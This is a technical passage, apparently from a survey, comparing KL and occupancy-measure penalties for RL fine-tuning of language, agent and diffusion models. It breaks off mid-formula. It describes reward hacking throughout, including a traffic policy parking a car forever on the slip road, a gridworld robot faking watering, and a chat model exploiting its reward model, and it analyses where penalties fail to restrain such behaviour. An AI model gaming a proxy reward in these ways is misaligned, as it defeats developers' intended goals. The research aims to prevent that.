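A gradient that is correct for the KL at each token can be wrong for the KL over the whole response, because each token changes the contexts in which later tokens appear. The full gradient multiplies ∇log policy(yₜ) by the sum of the log-ratios from token t to the end of the response, while the gradient of a token-level loss uses only the log-ratio at token t.

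Suppose both models begin a response with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability. After "Yes" they behave identically, but after "No" the KL between their continuations is 3 nats. The KL over the whole response is 1.5 nats, but the KL at the first token is zero, so a token-level loss provides no gradient for changing the first token's probabilities. Training with the full gradient would reduce the probability of "No" to about 5%, which would lower the total KL to 0.64 nats even if the continuations stayed the same.

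In the imitation experiment, the full gradient reduced the KL faster than the best token-level loss. Reducing the gradient's noise helped further, both by comparing each response with the others in its group and by leaving out the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which contribute zero on average.

With k3, a token-level loss sums the forward KL at each token, using prefixes sampled from the policy. The forward KL over full responses would use prefixes sampled from the reference model. Tang and Munos therefore conclude that this loss does not follow even part of the gradient of any standard divergence over responses.

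Zhang and Ba disagree that the full gradient is preferable for reasoning models. The full gradient penalises every token for all the divergence that follows, which they consider unhelpful when responses are long and rewards are reliable. GRPO with a token-level penalty averaged 31.2% on question answering with a search engine, while WARP, which uses a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the gradient.

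### Four ways to apply the penalty

Early RLHF systems put k1 in the reward, and GRPO later popularized k3 in the loss. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared all four ways of placing k1 or k3 in the reward or the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Each update used freshly sampled responses, and β was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

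| | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, highest accuracy of the four |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable for several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Incorrect | Partial or complete collapse for every β |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable, lower accuracy |

Shah and colleagues suggest that k1 in the loss causes instability because it adds noise to the gradient, even though its own gradient is zero on average. A larger β increases that noise. Llama was more sensitive to it than Qwen.

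The two stable configurations differed in final accuracy. The table shows the relative improvement at β = 0.05 from using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss. The tests on other subjects covered college physics, chemistry and biology.

| | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

A separate experiment suggests that a correct gradient matters more than the choice of estimator. With Qwen at β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes its gradient correct. This version outperformed k3 in the loss alone on every evaluation and had the best results of any version tested on the other subjects.

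The results do not show that the correct penalty protects better against reward hacking, because the reward came from an automatic check of the final answer and there was no learned reward model to exploit. Weaker penalties gave higher accuracy with both stable configurations, and in a further experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty worked best. The same β also does not keep policies trained with different penalties at the same distance from the reference model, so part of the advantage of k1 in the reward could come from a weaker effective restraint. In one comparison, the policies trained with k1 in the reward had less varied outputs and a higher forward KL, though Shah and colleagues did not think this explained the difference in accuracy.

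The experiments are also good evidence that k3 in the loss is a usable penalty. Training was stable at every strength tested, and the gradient of k3 pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Using k3 in the loss is therefore a very different kind of error from using k1 in the loss, which does not restrain the policy.

That stability depends on computing k3 per token. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains language models that write by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. These models do not provide next-token probabilities, so the penalty has to use an approximate probability of the whole response. If the reference model's log-probability for a response is 10 higher than the policy's, w is about 22,000, and k3 is almost as large. On Sudoku puzzles, training with k3 made little progress, and training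 with k1 collapsed to zero reward. Training with k2, which contains no exponential, was stable and reached the highest reward.

### Samples from an older policy

These gradient calculations assume that the current policy generated the responses. On tokens from any other source, k3 remains non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL, according to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. The gradient of k2 also becomes biased on these tokens, though generally less than those of k1 and k3, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*.

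PPO's usual penalty has a gap of its own. Amini and colleagues point out that common PPO code calculates the log-ratio between the behaviour policy and the reference model, and leaves it unchanged while the policy updates. The intended KL has two parts:

KL(policy || reference) = average of log[behaviour(y)/reference(y)] + KL(policy || behaviour),

where the average is over the current policy's responses. The code penalises only the average log-ratio. Amini and colleagues argue that PPO's clipping already constrains KL(policy || behaviour). However, clipping does not reliably enforce even its own limit on the probability ratio, so some movement can escape both restraints during an update. The log-ratios of the next batch include this movement, since the updated policy writes that batch.

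Even a biased penalty can help when responses are out of date. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, sampling responses in parallel with the updates. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but unstable with no penalty or with the other two configurations. The mathematics model again did better in evaluations with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss.

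### Using the whole next-token distribution

Much of the noise in these estimates comes from using only the sampled token, although both models provide probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Amini and colleagues reduce it with Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique. At each position in a sampled response, they replace k1 with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions. Summing these values over the response gives an estimate that is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than k1. The estimate still depends on which prefixes the policy sampled. In the film-review experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, about the same reduction as doubling the number of sampled responses. The extra computation is small compared with running the model.

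Differentiating the exact token-level KL still ignores how earlier tokens affect later ones. Amini and colleagues therefore derive a separate gradient estimator, which multiplies each log-ratio by the gradient of the next token's log-probability plus the gradient of the log-probability of the tokens before it. They also warn against inserting the exact token-level KL into the usual PPO penalty. PPO's formula reweights the sampled tokens to match the current policy, but the inserted sum would average over possible next tokens under the behaviour policy, which introduces a bias.

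They used their gradient in RLHF on GPT-2, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Over five runs, the new estimate gave consistently high rewards at moderate KL, while results with the ordinary estimate varied substantially. They then trained 18 models with each estimate at various penalty strengths. Of the models for which no other model had both a higher reward and a lower KL, 76% were trained with the new estimate, as were 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. This is convincing evidence of a benefit on a small task, but they did not test larger models or long responses.

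Storing full distributions takes a lot of memory, since modern vocabularies often contain 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Zhang and Ba therefore calculate the KL exactly for only the k most likely tokens. They sample one token from the remainder and weight its contribution by the remainder's total probability. (This k is a number of tokens and has nothing to do with the names k1, k2 and k3.)

The simplest version of this top-k estimate has the correct value but the wrong gradient. For reverse KL, the gradient includes an extra term that moves probability away from the k most likely tokens. Adding a correction that equals zero but has a nonzero gradient cancels this term.

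Zhang and Ba tested the estimates on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that answers questions using a search engine. The table shows average accuracy on seven datasets. Every version except plain GRPO replaces the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy, and the top-k versions use 32 tokens.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with k3 in the loss | 31.2% |
| k3 in the loss, moving-average reference | 34.8% |
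| Top-k reverse KL, corrected | 36.4% |
| Top-k reverse KL, with the extra push | 42.5% |
| Top-k forward KL, corrected | 42.3% |

k3 in the loss and top-k forward KL have the same average token-level gradient, so the increase in accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3% probably comes from lower noise. Leaving the sampled token out of the remainder gave almost the same accuracy, 42.2%.

Forward KL did much better than reverse KL with a corrected gradient. Reverse KL caught up only when Zhang and Ba kept the bias in its gradient, which encourages more varied output. This conflicts with Shah and colleagues' recommendation to use correct gradients for reverse KL by default. The studies differ in their tasks and reference models, and Zhang and Ba's corrected gradient is correct only at the level of individual tokens. Still, their results show that the exact gradient of the intended penalty need not give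 the highest accuracy. The case for the correct gradient is stronger when the goal is to limit the distance from the original model, because that gradient reduces the quantity being limited.

### Dividing by response length

Training code often averages token terms instead of summing them. The version of GRPO that Ou and colleagues describe averages the reward part of the objective over the tokens of each response. If the code averages the penalty in the same way, the balance between reward and penalty within each response stays the same, but a token in a 4,000-token response counts a tenth as much as one in a 400-token response. Shah and colleagues instead divide by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which gives every token the same weight.

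Averaging only the penalty is a much larger change. Suppose β is 0.1 and a 400-token response has log-ratios that add up to 10. Subtracting β times the sum lowers the reward by 1, while subtracting β times the average lowers it by 0.0025, as if β were 400 times smaller. The policy could halve the averaged penalty, without changing the sum, by adding another 400 tokens to which both models assign the same probability.

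The same division can make recorded values misleading. An average of 0.01 nats per token amounts to 4 nats for a 400-token response and 40 nats for a 4,000-token response. If responses grow longer during training, KL per token can stay flat while the KL over whole responses increases substantially.

### Fixed and adaptive penalties

A fixed β sets the penalty per nat of KL but does not cap the total KL. The policy gains from moving further from the reference policy as long as the extra reward exceeds β times the extra KL. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum under the intended penalty has a KL of at most 1/β nats (5 nats at β = 0.2), because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. Learned reward models often have no such fixed range.

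The KL that a given β permits therefore depends on the scale of the reward. In the single-choice example, the intended penalty leads to a KL of 0.51 nats when the reward is 1. Doubling the reward to 2 raises the probability of the rewarded response from 12.9% to 95.7% and the KL to 6.4 nats. Halving β would have the same effect, as would resetting the reference model once and repeating the optimisation. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds against successive references lead to the same optimum as dividing β by k.

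An adaptive β comes closer to limiting the KL than a fixed β does. During training, the algorithm raises β when the measured KL is above a target and lowers it when the KL is below. Ziegler and colleagues used this method to keep their policy's KL near 10 nats. In the example with the doubled reward, an algorithm with a target of 0.51 nats would raise β from 0.2 to 0.4 and bring the probability of the rewarded response back to 12.9%.

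Adaptive control of β depends on both the KL estimate and its gradient. The algorithm reacts only after the measured KL has passed the target, and the measurement is an average over prompts, so the KL on some prompts can be far higher. If the samples used for k3 miss a response that is common under the reference model but that the policy has nearly stopped giving, the measured KL will be too low, and the algorithm may reduce β when it should raise it. With k1 in the loss, a higher β adds noise without pulling the policy back toward the reference, so the algorithm could keep raising β while the KL continued to grow.

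With k3 in the loss, an adaptive β can compensate for much of the error. In the original single-choice example, β would settle at about 0.88 instead of 0.2 and produce the same 12.9% as the intended penalty. The match is exact because only one response has a reward, so the KL target determines how much probability that response can gain. When responses have many different rewards, the two penalties distribute the same total KL differently, and k3 in the loss generally achieves less reward.

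## Small changes in actions and large changes in outcomes

The KL penalty on a language model compares next-token probabilities. In other kinds of reinforcement learning, the usual penalty compares action probabilities in each state. But harm often depends on which states the policy reaches, and small differences across many choices can lead to very different states.

### A random walk

Suppose a marker starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The reference policy moves it up with probability 0.50, and the new policy with probability 0.55. The KL at each step is

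0.55 log(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 log(0.45/0.50) = 0.005 nats.

After 400 steps, the average position under the reference policy is 0, with a standard deviation of 20. Under the new policy, the average is 40, two standard deviations higher. If positions of 60 or more are harmful, the chance of ending at one rises from 0.16% to 17%.

By the chain rule, the KL over the whole walk is 2 nats, and a developer would notice this by adding up the KL of each step. However, many objectives average both the reward and the penalty over time. The average penalty stays at 0.005 nats however long the walk lasts, while the marker keeps moving away. If the proxy reward rises with the marker's position, a penalty weight that restrains the policy over 40 steps will be far too weak over 4,000.

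### Comparing the states that policies reach

An occupancy measure describes where a policy spends its time. For state s, action a and discount factor γ, it is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[ Σₜ γᵗ × (1 if the policy is in s and takes a at step t, otherwise 0) ].

Sampling from a policy's occupancy measure μ is the same as stopping a run with probability 1 − γ after each step and recording the last state and action. The average of any reward function over μ is the policy's discounted average reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same reward.

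The data-processing inequality relates the two kinds of penalty. The last state and action are a summary of the run that led to them, so

KL(μ_policy || μ_reference) ≤ (average action KL) / (1 − γ).

With a discount of 0.99, the occupancy KL can be up to 100 times the average action KL. In the random walk, it is 0.43 nats, about 85 times the average action KL. The action penalty can also be too strict. If a robot switches between two equally good routes around a pillar, its actions at the fork change completely, but most of the states it visits stay the same.

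When a policy has strayed into unfamiliar states, an action penalty favours whatever the reference policy would do there, even if the reference policy has never learned to handle such states. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) explains that an occupancy constraint instead favours actions that lead back to familiar states.

### A lower bound on true reward

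Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use occupancy measures to define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which serves as the reference model. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

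Correlation is a stricter test than a small average error. In the toy model of Dandapanthula and colleagues, the judge had a tiny average error but a correlation of −1 with quality, so it would not count as a proxy under this definition.

If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the main theorem is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²(μ_policy || μ_base)) ].

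The proof starts from the variance of the proxy reward minus r times the true reward, which is 1 − r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any function can change between two distributions by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain minus r times the true gain is therefore at most √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem. The proof requires only finite variances, so it covers many of the heavy-tailed rewards for which a KL limit fails.

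Suppose the policy gains 0.4 standard deviations in proxy reward at a chi-squared divergence of 0.25. If the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.8, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or 0.125. If the correlation is 0.5, the lower bound is −0.07, so improvement is not guaranteed.

The bound is demanding when the correlation is weak. The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², and the bound is positive only if the gain is above √(1 − r²) times that maximum. This threshold is 60% of the maximum at r = 0.8, 87% at r = 0.5 and 95% at r = 0.3. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the lowest true gain that the correlation allows:

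r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the example with r = 0.8, this raises the guarantee from 0.125 to 0.14. The improved bound becomes positive at the same proxy gain as the original, so a better proof from the same information would not lower that threshold.

Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. Maximising the bound is still safe then, because the base policy has a bound of zero, but doing so may produce no improvement. The policy must also avoid every state and action that the base policy never visits, since visiting even one makes χ² infinite.

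### Why action penalties give no such bound

A second theorem covers penalties that are any increasing function of the average f-divergence between action distributions. The f-divergences include KL and chi-squared. For each such penalty, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true reward.

The proof uses an environment with a good state, where the true reward is 1 and the proxy reward is −1, and a bad state, where the values are reversed. Two other states, where the rewards agree, bring the overall correlation between them to r. In an example with r = 0.5 and a discount of 0.99, the base policy has a 1% chance per step of moving from the good state to the bad one, and it never returns. A new policy doubles that chance to 2%.

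The share of time in the good state falls from 12.5% to 8.3%, and the share in the bad state rises from 12.5% to 16.7%. The proxy reward rises by 0.083 and the true reward falls by 0.083. The average action KL is only 0.0003, so the penalty would need a weight of about 250 to cancel the gain in proxy reward. If the discount is 0.999 and the probabilities of leaving are 0.1% and 0.2%, the rewards change by the same amounts but the required weight is about 2,600. The chi-squared divergence between the states visited is 0.028 in both cases, and the occupancy bound is correctly negative.

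Because the proof fixes the form of the penalty before choosing a long enough horizon, it does not rule out a weight that grows with the horizon. If a developer sums the action KL over steps instead of averaging it, the sum is at least as large as the occupancy KL, so Mroueh's inequality limits the loss of true reward when that reward is sub-Gaussian. However, summing would also penalize every harmless change in the policy's actions.

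### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings.

- *Traffic:* the policy controls a few cars merging onto a motorway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. Without a penalty, a car stops on the slip road forever so that the motorway traffic can go faster.
- *Pandemic:* the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
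- *Glucose:* the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy emphasises the cost of treatment and the true reward measures the patient's health risk.
- *Gridworld:* a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered.
- *Chat:* a 1.4-billion-parameter model trains against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplies the true reward.

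The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
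| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | |
| State occupancy chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | |

Glucose monitoring most resembles the random walk. A run lasts 5,760 steps (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*). A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. None of the 21 action-penalty settings had a better median score than the base policy. The best occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base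 policy and the policy trained on the true reward.

The results elsewhere are less one-sided. In traffic, both action penalties performed almost as well as the best occupancy penalty, and the chi-squared penalty on states alone did much worse than either. In the pandemic simulation, the best occupancy penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap.

These scores are all optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the penalty weights. For glucose, only 6 of the 21 weights for the state-action occupancy penalty beat the base policy. At the strongest weights, the scores fell to between −113 and −119. An exact penalty of unlimited strength would reproduce the base policy's score of −72.6, so errors in the estimated penalty are a likely cause. The strongest action KL penalty also scored below the base policy, at −88.6, so imperfect training may explain part of the action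 penalties' failure too.

The KL penalty in the chat experiment was k3 in the loss, which has the gradient of forward KL, so the results do not compare chi-squared with the usual RLHF penalty. The chi-squared penalty had the same forward-KL gradient plus half the gradient of χ²(policy || reference). The results therefore suggest that adding a chi-squared term to forward KL helps. Against the original model's responses, the five chi-squared runs had win rates of 52% to 54%, while the KL runs ranged from 12% to 54% because one had learned to exploit its reward model.

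### Chatbots and agents

The chat column has no occupancy scores because the two kinds of penalty are the same for single-turn chat. The state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. The policy has no influence over which prompts arrive, so the probability of the prompt is the same under both policies and cancels from every ratio. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about training with automatic checks of answers, and adds that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not in which direction.

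The two KL penalties also match if each token is a separate action. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given prefix, so the prefix records every earlier choice. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the occupancy KL then equals the discounted sum of the action KLs. This equality is specific to KL. In the random walk, the chi-squared divergence is 0.01 per step, but 1 + χ² multiplies from step to step, so the divergence over all 400 steps is 52.

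Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Their proof that the penalties match for text assumes that each action has one certain result and that only one sequence of actions leads to each state. These assumptions rarely hold outside text generation.

However, randomness alone does not make the summed action KL differ from the occupancy KL. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), the state is the whole conversation, including the user's replies. With such a state, the probabilities of the environment's responses cancel in the derivation by Shi and colleagues, leaving only the ratios of the agent's action probabilities, so the summed action KL still equals the occupancy KL over transcripts.

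The size of a change in actions can differ from the size of its effect when the important state is something other than the transcript, such as the contents of a database or a user's health. Many transcripts can leave a database in the same condition, so an agent that rewords all its messages may have a large action KL and no effect on the database. Another agent may damage the database with a small action KL at every step. Suppose an agent runs an irreversible command with a probability of 0.1% at each step, and training raises this to 0.5%. The KL is only 0.004 nats per step, but over 200 steps the chance of running the command at least once rises from 18% to 63%. The KL summed over all steps would still limit this kind of change, but only loosely in a long task.

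### A classifier in place of the divergence

An algorithm cannot calculate occupancy measures directly in a large environment, because it would need to know how often both policies reach every state. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Their algorithm, ORPO (Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization), repeats these steps:

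1. Run the current policy and the base policy in the environment.
2. Train the discriminator to identify which policy produced each pair of state and action. With perfect training, its output d equals log(μ_policy / μ_base).
3. Estimate χ² as the average of exp(d) − 1 over the current policy's samples.
4. Subtract a penalty proportional to exp(d) / √χ² from the proxy reward at each step, up to a constant that does not affect the objective.
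5. Update the policy with PPO.

The discriminator is itself a surrogate. In the glucose simulation, its output closely matched the exact log-ratio for a policy trained with ORPO. It is least reliable, however, in states that the base policy never visits, which are the states where its accuracy matters most for the theorem. The penalty there should be infinite, but a network trained on a finite sample produces a finite number. Large outputs also made training unstable, so Laidlaw and colleagues capped the penalty. In the pandemic simulation the cap was 0.1 per step, only slightly more than the proxy reward's standard deviation of 0.08.

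Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still visited states and actions that the base policy rarely or never reached. They traced this to the original implementation, which gave the discriminator only a few updates per round. Training the discriminator more substantially reduced these visits and improved the policies' worst-case rewards. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare events.

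The theoretical guarantee for the discriminator has the same weakness. It bounds the average error in the ratio over the base policy's samples, so a large error on a state that policy rarely visits has little effect. Suppose the base policy visits a state one time in a million and the new policy visits it one time in 200. The true ratio there is 5,000, and this state alone adds 25 to χ². A discriminator that estimates a ratio of zero there and is exact everywhere else has an average error of only 0.005. The bound also includes a term that shrinks as the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that term takes 16 times as much data.

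### When no penalty weight works

Even an exact occupancy penalty may not favour the right policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. For each gridworld, they trained a safe policy in a version where cheating was impossible, a hacking policy on the proxy reward and a desired policy on the true reward. They then calculated whether any penalty weight would rank the desired policy above the other two.

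Suppose the safe policy has a proxy reward of 10, the desired policy has 12 at a divergence of 2 from the safe one, and the hacking policy has 30 at a divergence of 3. No weight on the divergence penalty makes the desired policy score highest, because it beats the safe policy only if the weight is below 1 and beats the hacking policy only if the weight is above 18.

The table shows how many of ten runs had a suitable weight. The test requires policies with some randomness, so Opryshko and colleagues used either softmax policies, which are more likely to choose actions with higher estimated value, or ε-greedy policies, which took the best action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise.

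| | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, KL | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| ε-greedy, KL | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

This is good evidence that the penalty often cannot select the policy a developer most wants, but weaker evidence that training with the penalty would fail, because the test compares only three fixed policies. A fourth policy that improves on the safe one without cheating might maximise the penalised objective. Training with ORPO produced such a policy in ORPO's own tomato gridworld, where the true reward rose from 5.86 to 9.17.

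The quality of the base policy may explain much of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues made their gridworld base policy by training on the true reward and then adding 10% random actions, so it already behaved well and was close to the desired policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same four simulated environments, with some changes, but weaker reference policies, such as a gridworld policy that had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. None of the divergence penalties they considered, including those on occupancy, worked well enough with these policies, because a penalty strong enough to stop the trained policy from exploiting the proxy also kept it close to a poor reference policy. They instead corrected the proxy reward, using preferences between runs of the trained policy and runs of the reference policy, and the resulting policies outperformed the reference policy in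 all four environments.

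## Diffusion models: bounding each denoising step

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. Fine-tuning methods treat each step as an action and the finished image as the outcome. The intended constraint limits the output KL, which is KL(policy || reference) between the finished images of the fine-tuned model (the policy) and those of the pre-trained generator (the reference). Most methods instead penalise the path KL, which compares whole sequences of steps. The path KL is never smaller than the output KL, so limiting it should also limit the output KL. In common setups, however, the penalty no longer bounds the divergence of the images users receive, or it leads to a different optimum.

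### From step penalties to a bound on images

Generation starts from an array of random numbers, x_T, with a standard normal distribution. At step t, the network uses the prompt and the noisy image xₜ to predict a mean μ(xₜ), and the sampler adds fresh noise:

xₜ₋₁ = μ(xₜ) + σₜ × noise.

The finished image is x₀. We can easily compute the probability of each step, but not the probability of a finished image, because countless paths lead to the same image. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, therefore replaced the output KL with an upper bound, which follows in three steps:

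1. The finished image is one part of the path, so by the data-processing inequality the output KL is at most the path KL.
2. By the chain rule, the path KL is the KL between the starting noises plus the average KL of each step. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the first term is zero.
3. At each step, the two models' distributions are normal with the same variance. The log-ratio of their densities at a point x is (‖x − μ_ref‖² − ‖x − μ‖²) / 2σ², and its average over the policy's samples is ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / 2σ².

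Together these give

output KL ≤ Σₜ E[ ‖μ(xₜ) − μ_ref(xₜ)‖² / 2σₜ² ],

where the average is over the noisy images that the policy produces. Unlike the one-sample estimates for language models, each term is exact for a given noisy image.

The gradient that DPOK uses leaves out the effect of earlier steps on later ones, as a token-level loss on a language model does. Fan and colleagues report that this gradient worked well and took less computation than the full one. *DLPO* (2024), on speech diffusion models, compares DPOK's separate penalty with one placed inside the reward. If the penalty inside the reward is the sampled log-ratio of the whole path, it supplies the missing term.

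Fan and colleagues tested the penalty by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", using ImageReward as the reward model. The policy trained without the penalty could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, while the one trained with it had both a high reward and a high score on a separate aesthetic measure. This comparison covers one prompt and 50 images per model. The penalty still allowed useful changes. For the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to produce pictures of a whiskey brand, and the fine-tuned model drew flowers.

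### A large path KL with identical images

The path KL can be far larger than the output KL it bounds. Suppose an image is a single number and the starting noise x is standard normal. The reference model outputs 0.9x plus noise of variance 0.19, and the policy outputs −0.9x plus the same noise. Both outputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 0.81 + 0.19 = 1, so the output KL is zero. But for a given x, the two means differ by 1.8x, so the path KL, averaged over x, is 1.8² / (2 × 0.19), or about 8.5 nats. For an image made of 1,000 such numbers, it would be about 8,500 nats. If 0.9 is replaced by 0.99 and the noise variance by 0.0199, the path KL per number rises to 98.5 nats, and without noise it is infinite.

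By the chain rule, the excess equals the average KL between the two models' distributions over paths to the same image. In this example, opposite starting noises lead to the same output.

A DNA experiment suggests that the excess can be large. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, 2024) fine-tuned diffusion models that generate eight-letter sequences. They recorded path KL terms of 82 and 110 for two methods that used a penalty. Only 65,536 such sequences exist, so if the reference model produced them all equally often, the KL between the distributions over sequences could not exceed 11.1 nats. The reference model was not exactly uniform, but its samples were varied, so most of the recorded divergence was probably in the paths rather than in the choice of sequence.

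### An optimum that depends on the starting noise

If training could also change the distribution of starting noise, the path KL would equal the output KL at the exact optimum. Uehara and colleagues prove that the optimal policy would then reach each image by the same paths as the reference model, in the same proportions. The finished images would follow the closed-form optimum, reference(x₀) exp(r(x₀)/β) / Z.

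Most methods keep the distribution of starting noise fixed, which changes the optimum. Each starting noise then has its own optimization problem, with its own constant Z, and the policy cannot sample promising starting noises more often.

Suppose there are two equally likely starting noises, A and B. From A, the reference model draws a dog 90% of the time, and from B it draws a cat 10% of the time. All other images are blurred. Dogs and cats have the same reward, which is high enough to multiply their odds against a blurred image by 9.

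| | Reference model | Optimum for output KL | Optimum for path KL, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 45% | 81% | 49% |
| Cat | 5% | 9% | 25% |
| Blurred | 50% | 10% | 26% |

The path penalty lowers the reward, because 26% of the images remain blurred instead of 10%. It also changes the balance between equally good images, which Korbak and colleagues valued the KL penalty for preserving. Dogs were nine times as common as cats and are now only twice as common. If the reward model had overrated the cats, the path penalty would have allowed more reward hacking than the intended penalty, since 25% of the images would be cats instead of 9%.

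Uehara and colleagues correct the bias by training a second diffusion process to generate the starting noise. In the example, this process would select A 82% of the time, which restores the intended percentages.

### Noise that erases the starting point

*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) removes the bias without learning a new starting distribution. It uses a "memoryless" noise schedule, which adds a very large amount of noise early in generation and almost none at the end. This makes the finished image independent of the starting noise, so Z is the same for every starting noise and the bias disappears.

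The method also applies to flow-matching models, which predict a velocity, the direction and speed at which the noisy image should change. These models usually follow the velocity without adding noise. If t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, the memoryless schedule for a common flow-matching design is σ² = 2t/(1 − t). Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, within the family of samplers they study, fine-tuning must use the memoryless schedule for the model to reach the intended optimum whatever noise is later used in sampling, including none.

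Each round of Adjoint Matching has three stages:

1. Generate images with the memoryless schedule.
2. Compute the gradient of the reward at each finished image and carry it backwards through the steps of the reference model.
3. Train the policy so that its change in velocity at each step matches this signal.

The backward calculation leaves out terms that average to zero at the optimum. Training therefore does not follow the exact gradient of the penalised reward, but it can still settle only at the intended optimum.

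The next table shows results for images generated without noise, after training against ImageReward. ClipScore measures text match, a reward model not used in training measures preference, and λ multiplies the reward. DRaFT-1 maximises the reward without a KL penalty, and DPO here is the version for diffusion models.

| | Text match | Preference | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
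| DPO | 27.8 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At nearly the same preference score, Adjoint Matching kept more diversity than DRaFT-1. This supports the penalised objective but does not show the effect of the noise schedule, because all the fine-tuned models in the table used memoryless noise in training. The evidence for the schedule is the proof and a one-dimensional demonstration in which constant noise led to the wrong distribution.

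The schedule must be approximated because the noise is infinite at t = 1. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shift the schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero, and *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that implementations have to cap the noise near the start and take smaller steps.

### Dropped weights and changed samplers

The bound applies to the sampler that training uses, with the exact weight on each step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, illustrate how much depends on both. Their method adds noise to a flow-matching model so that GRPO can train it, with σ² = a²t/(1 − t) and a constant a that sets the noise level. Substituting this into their formula for the KL of one step gives

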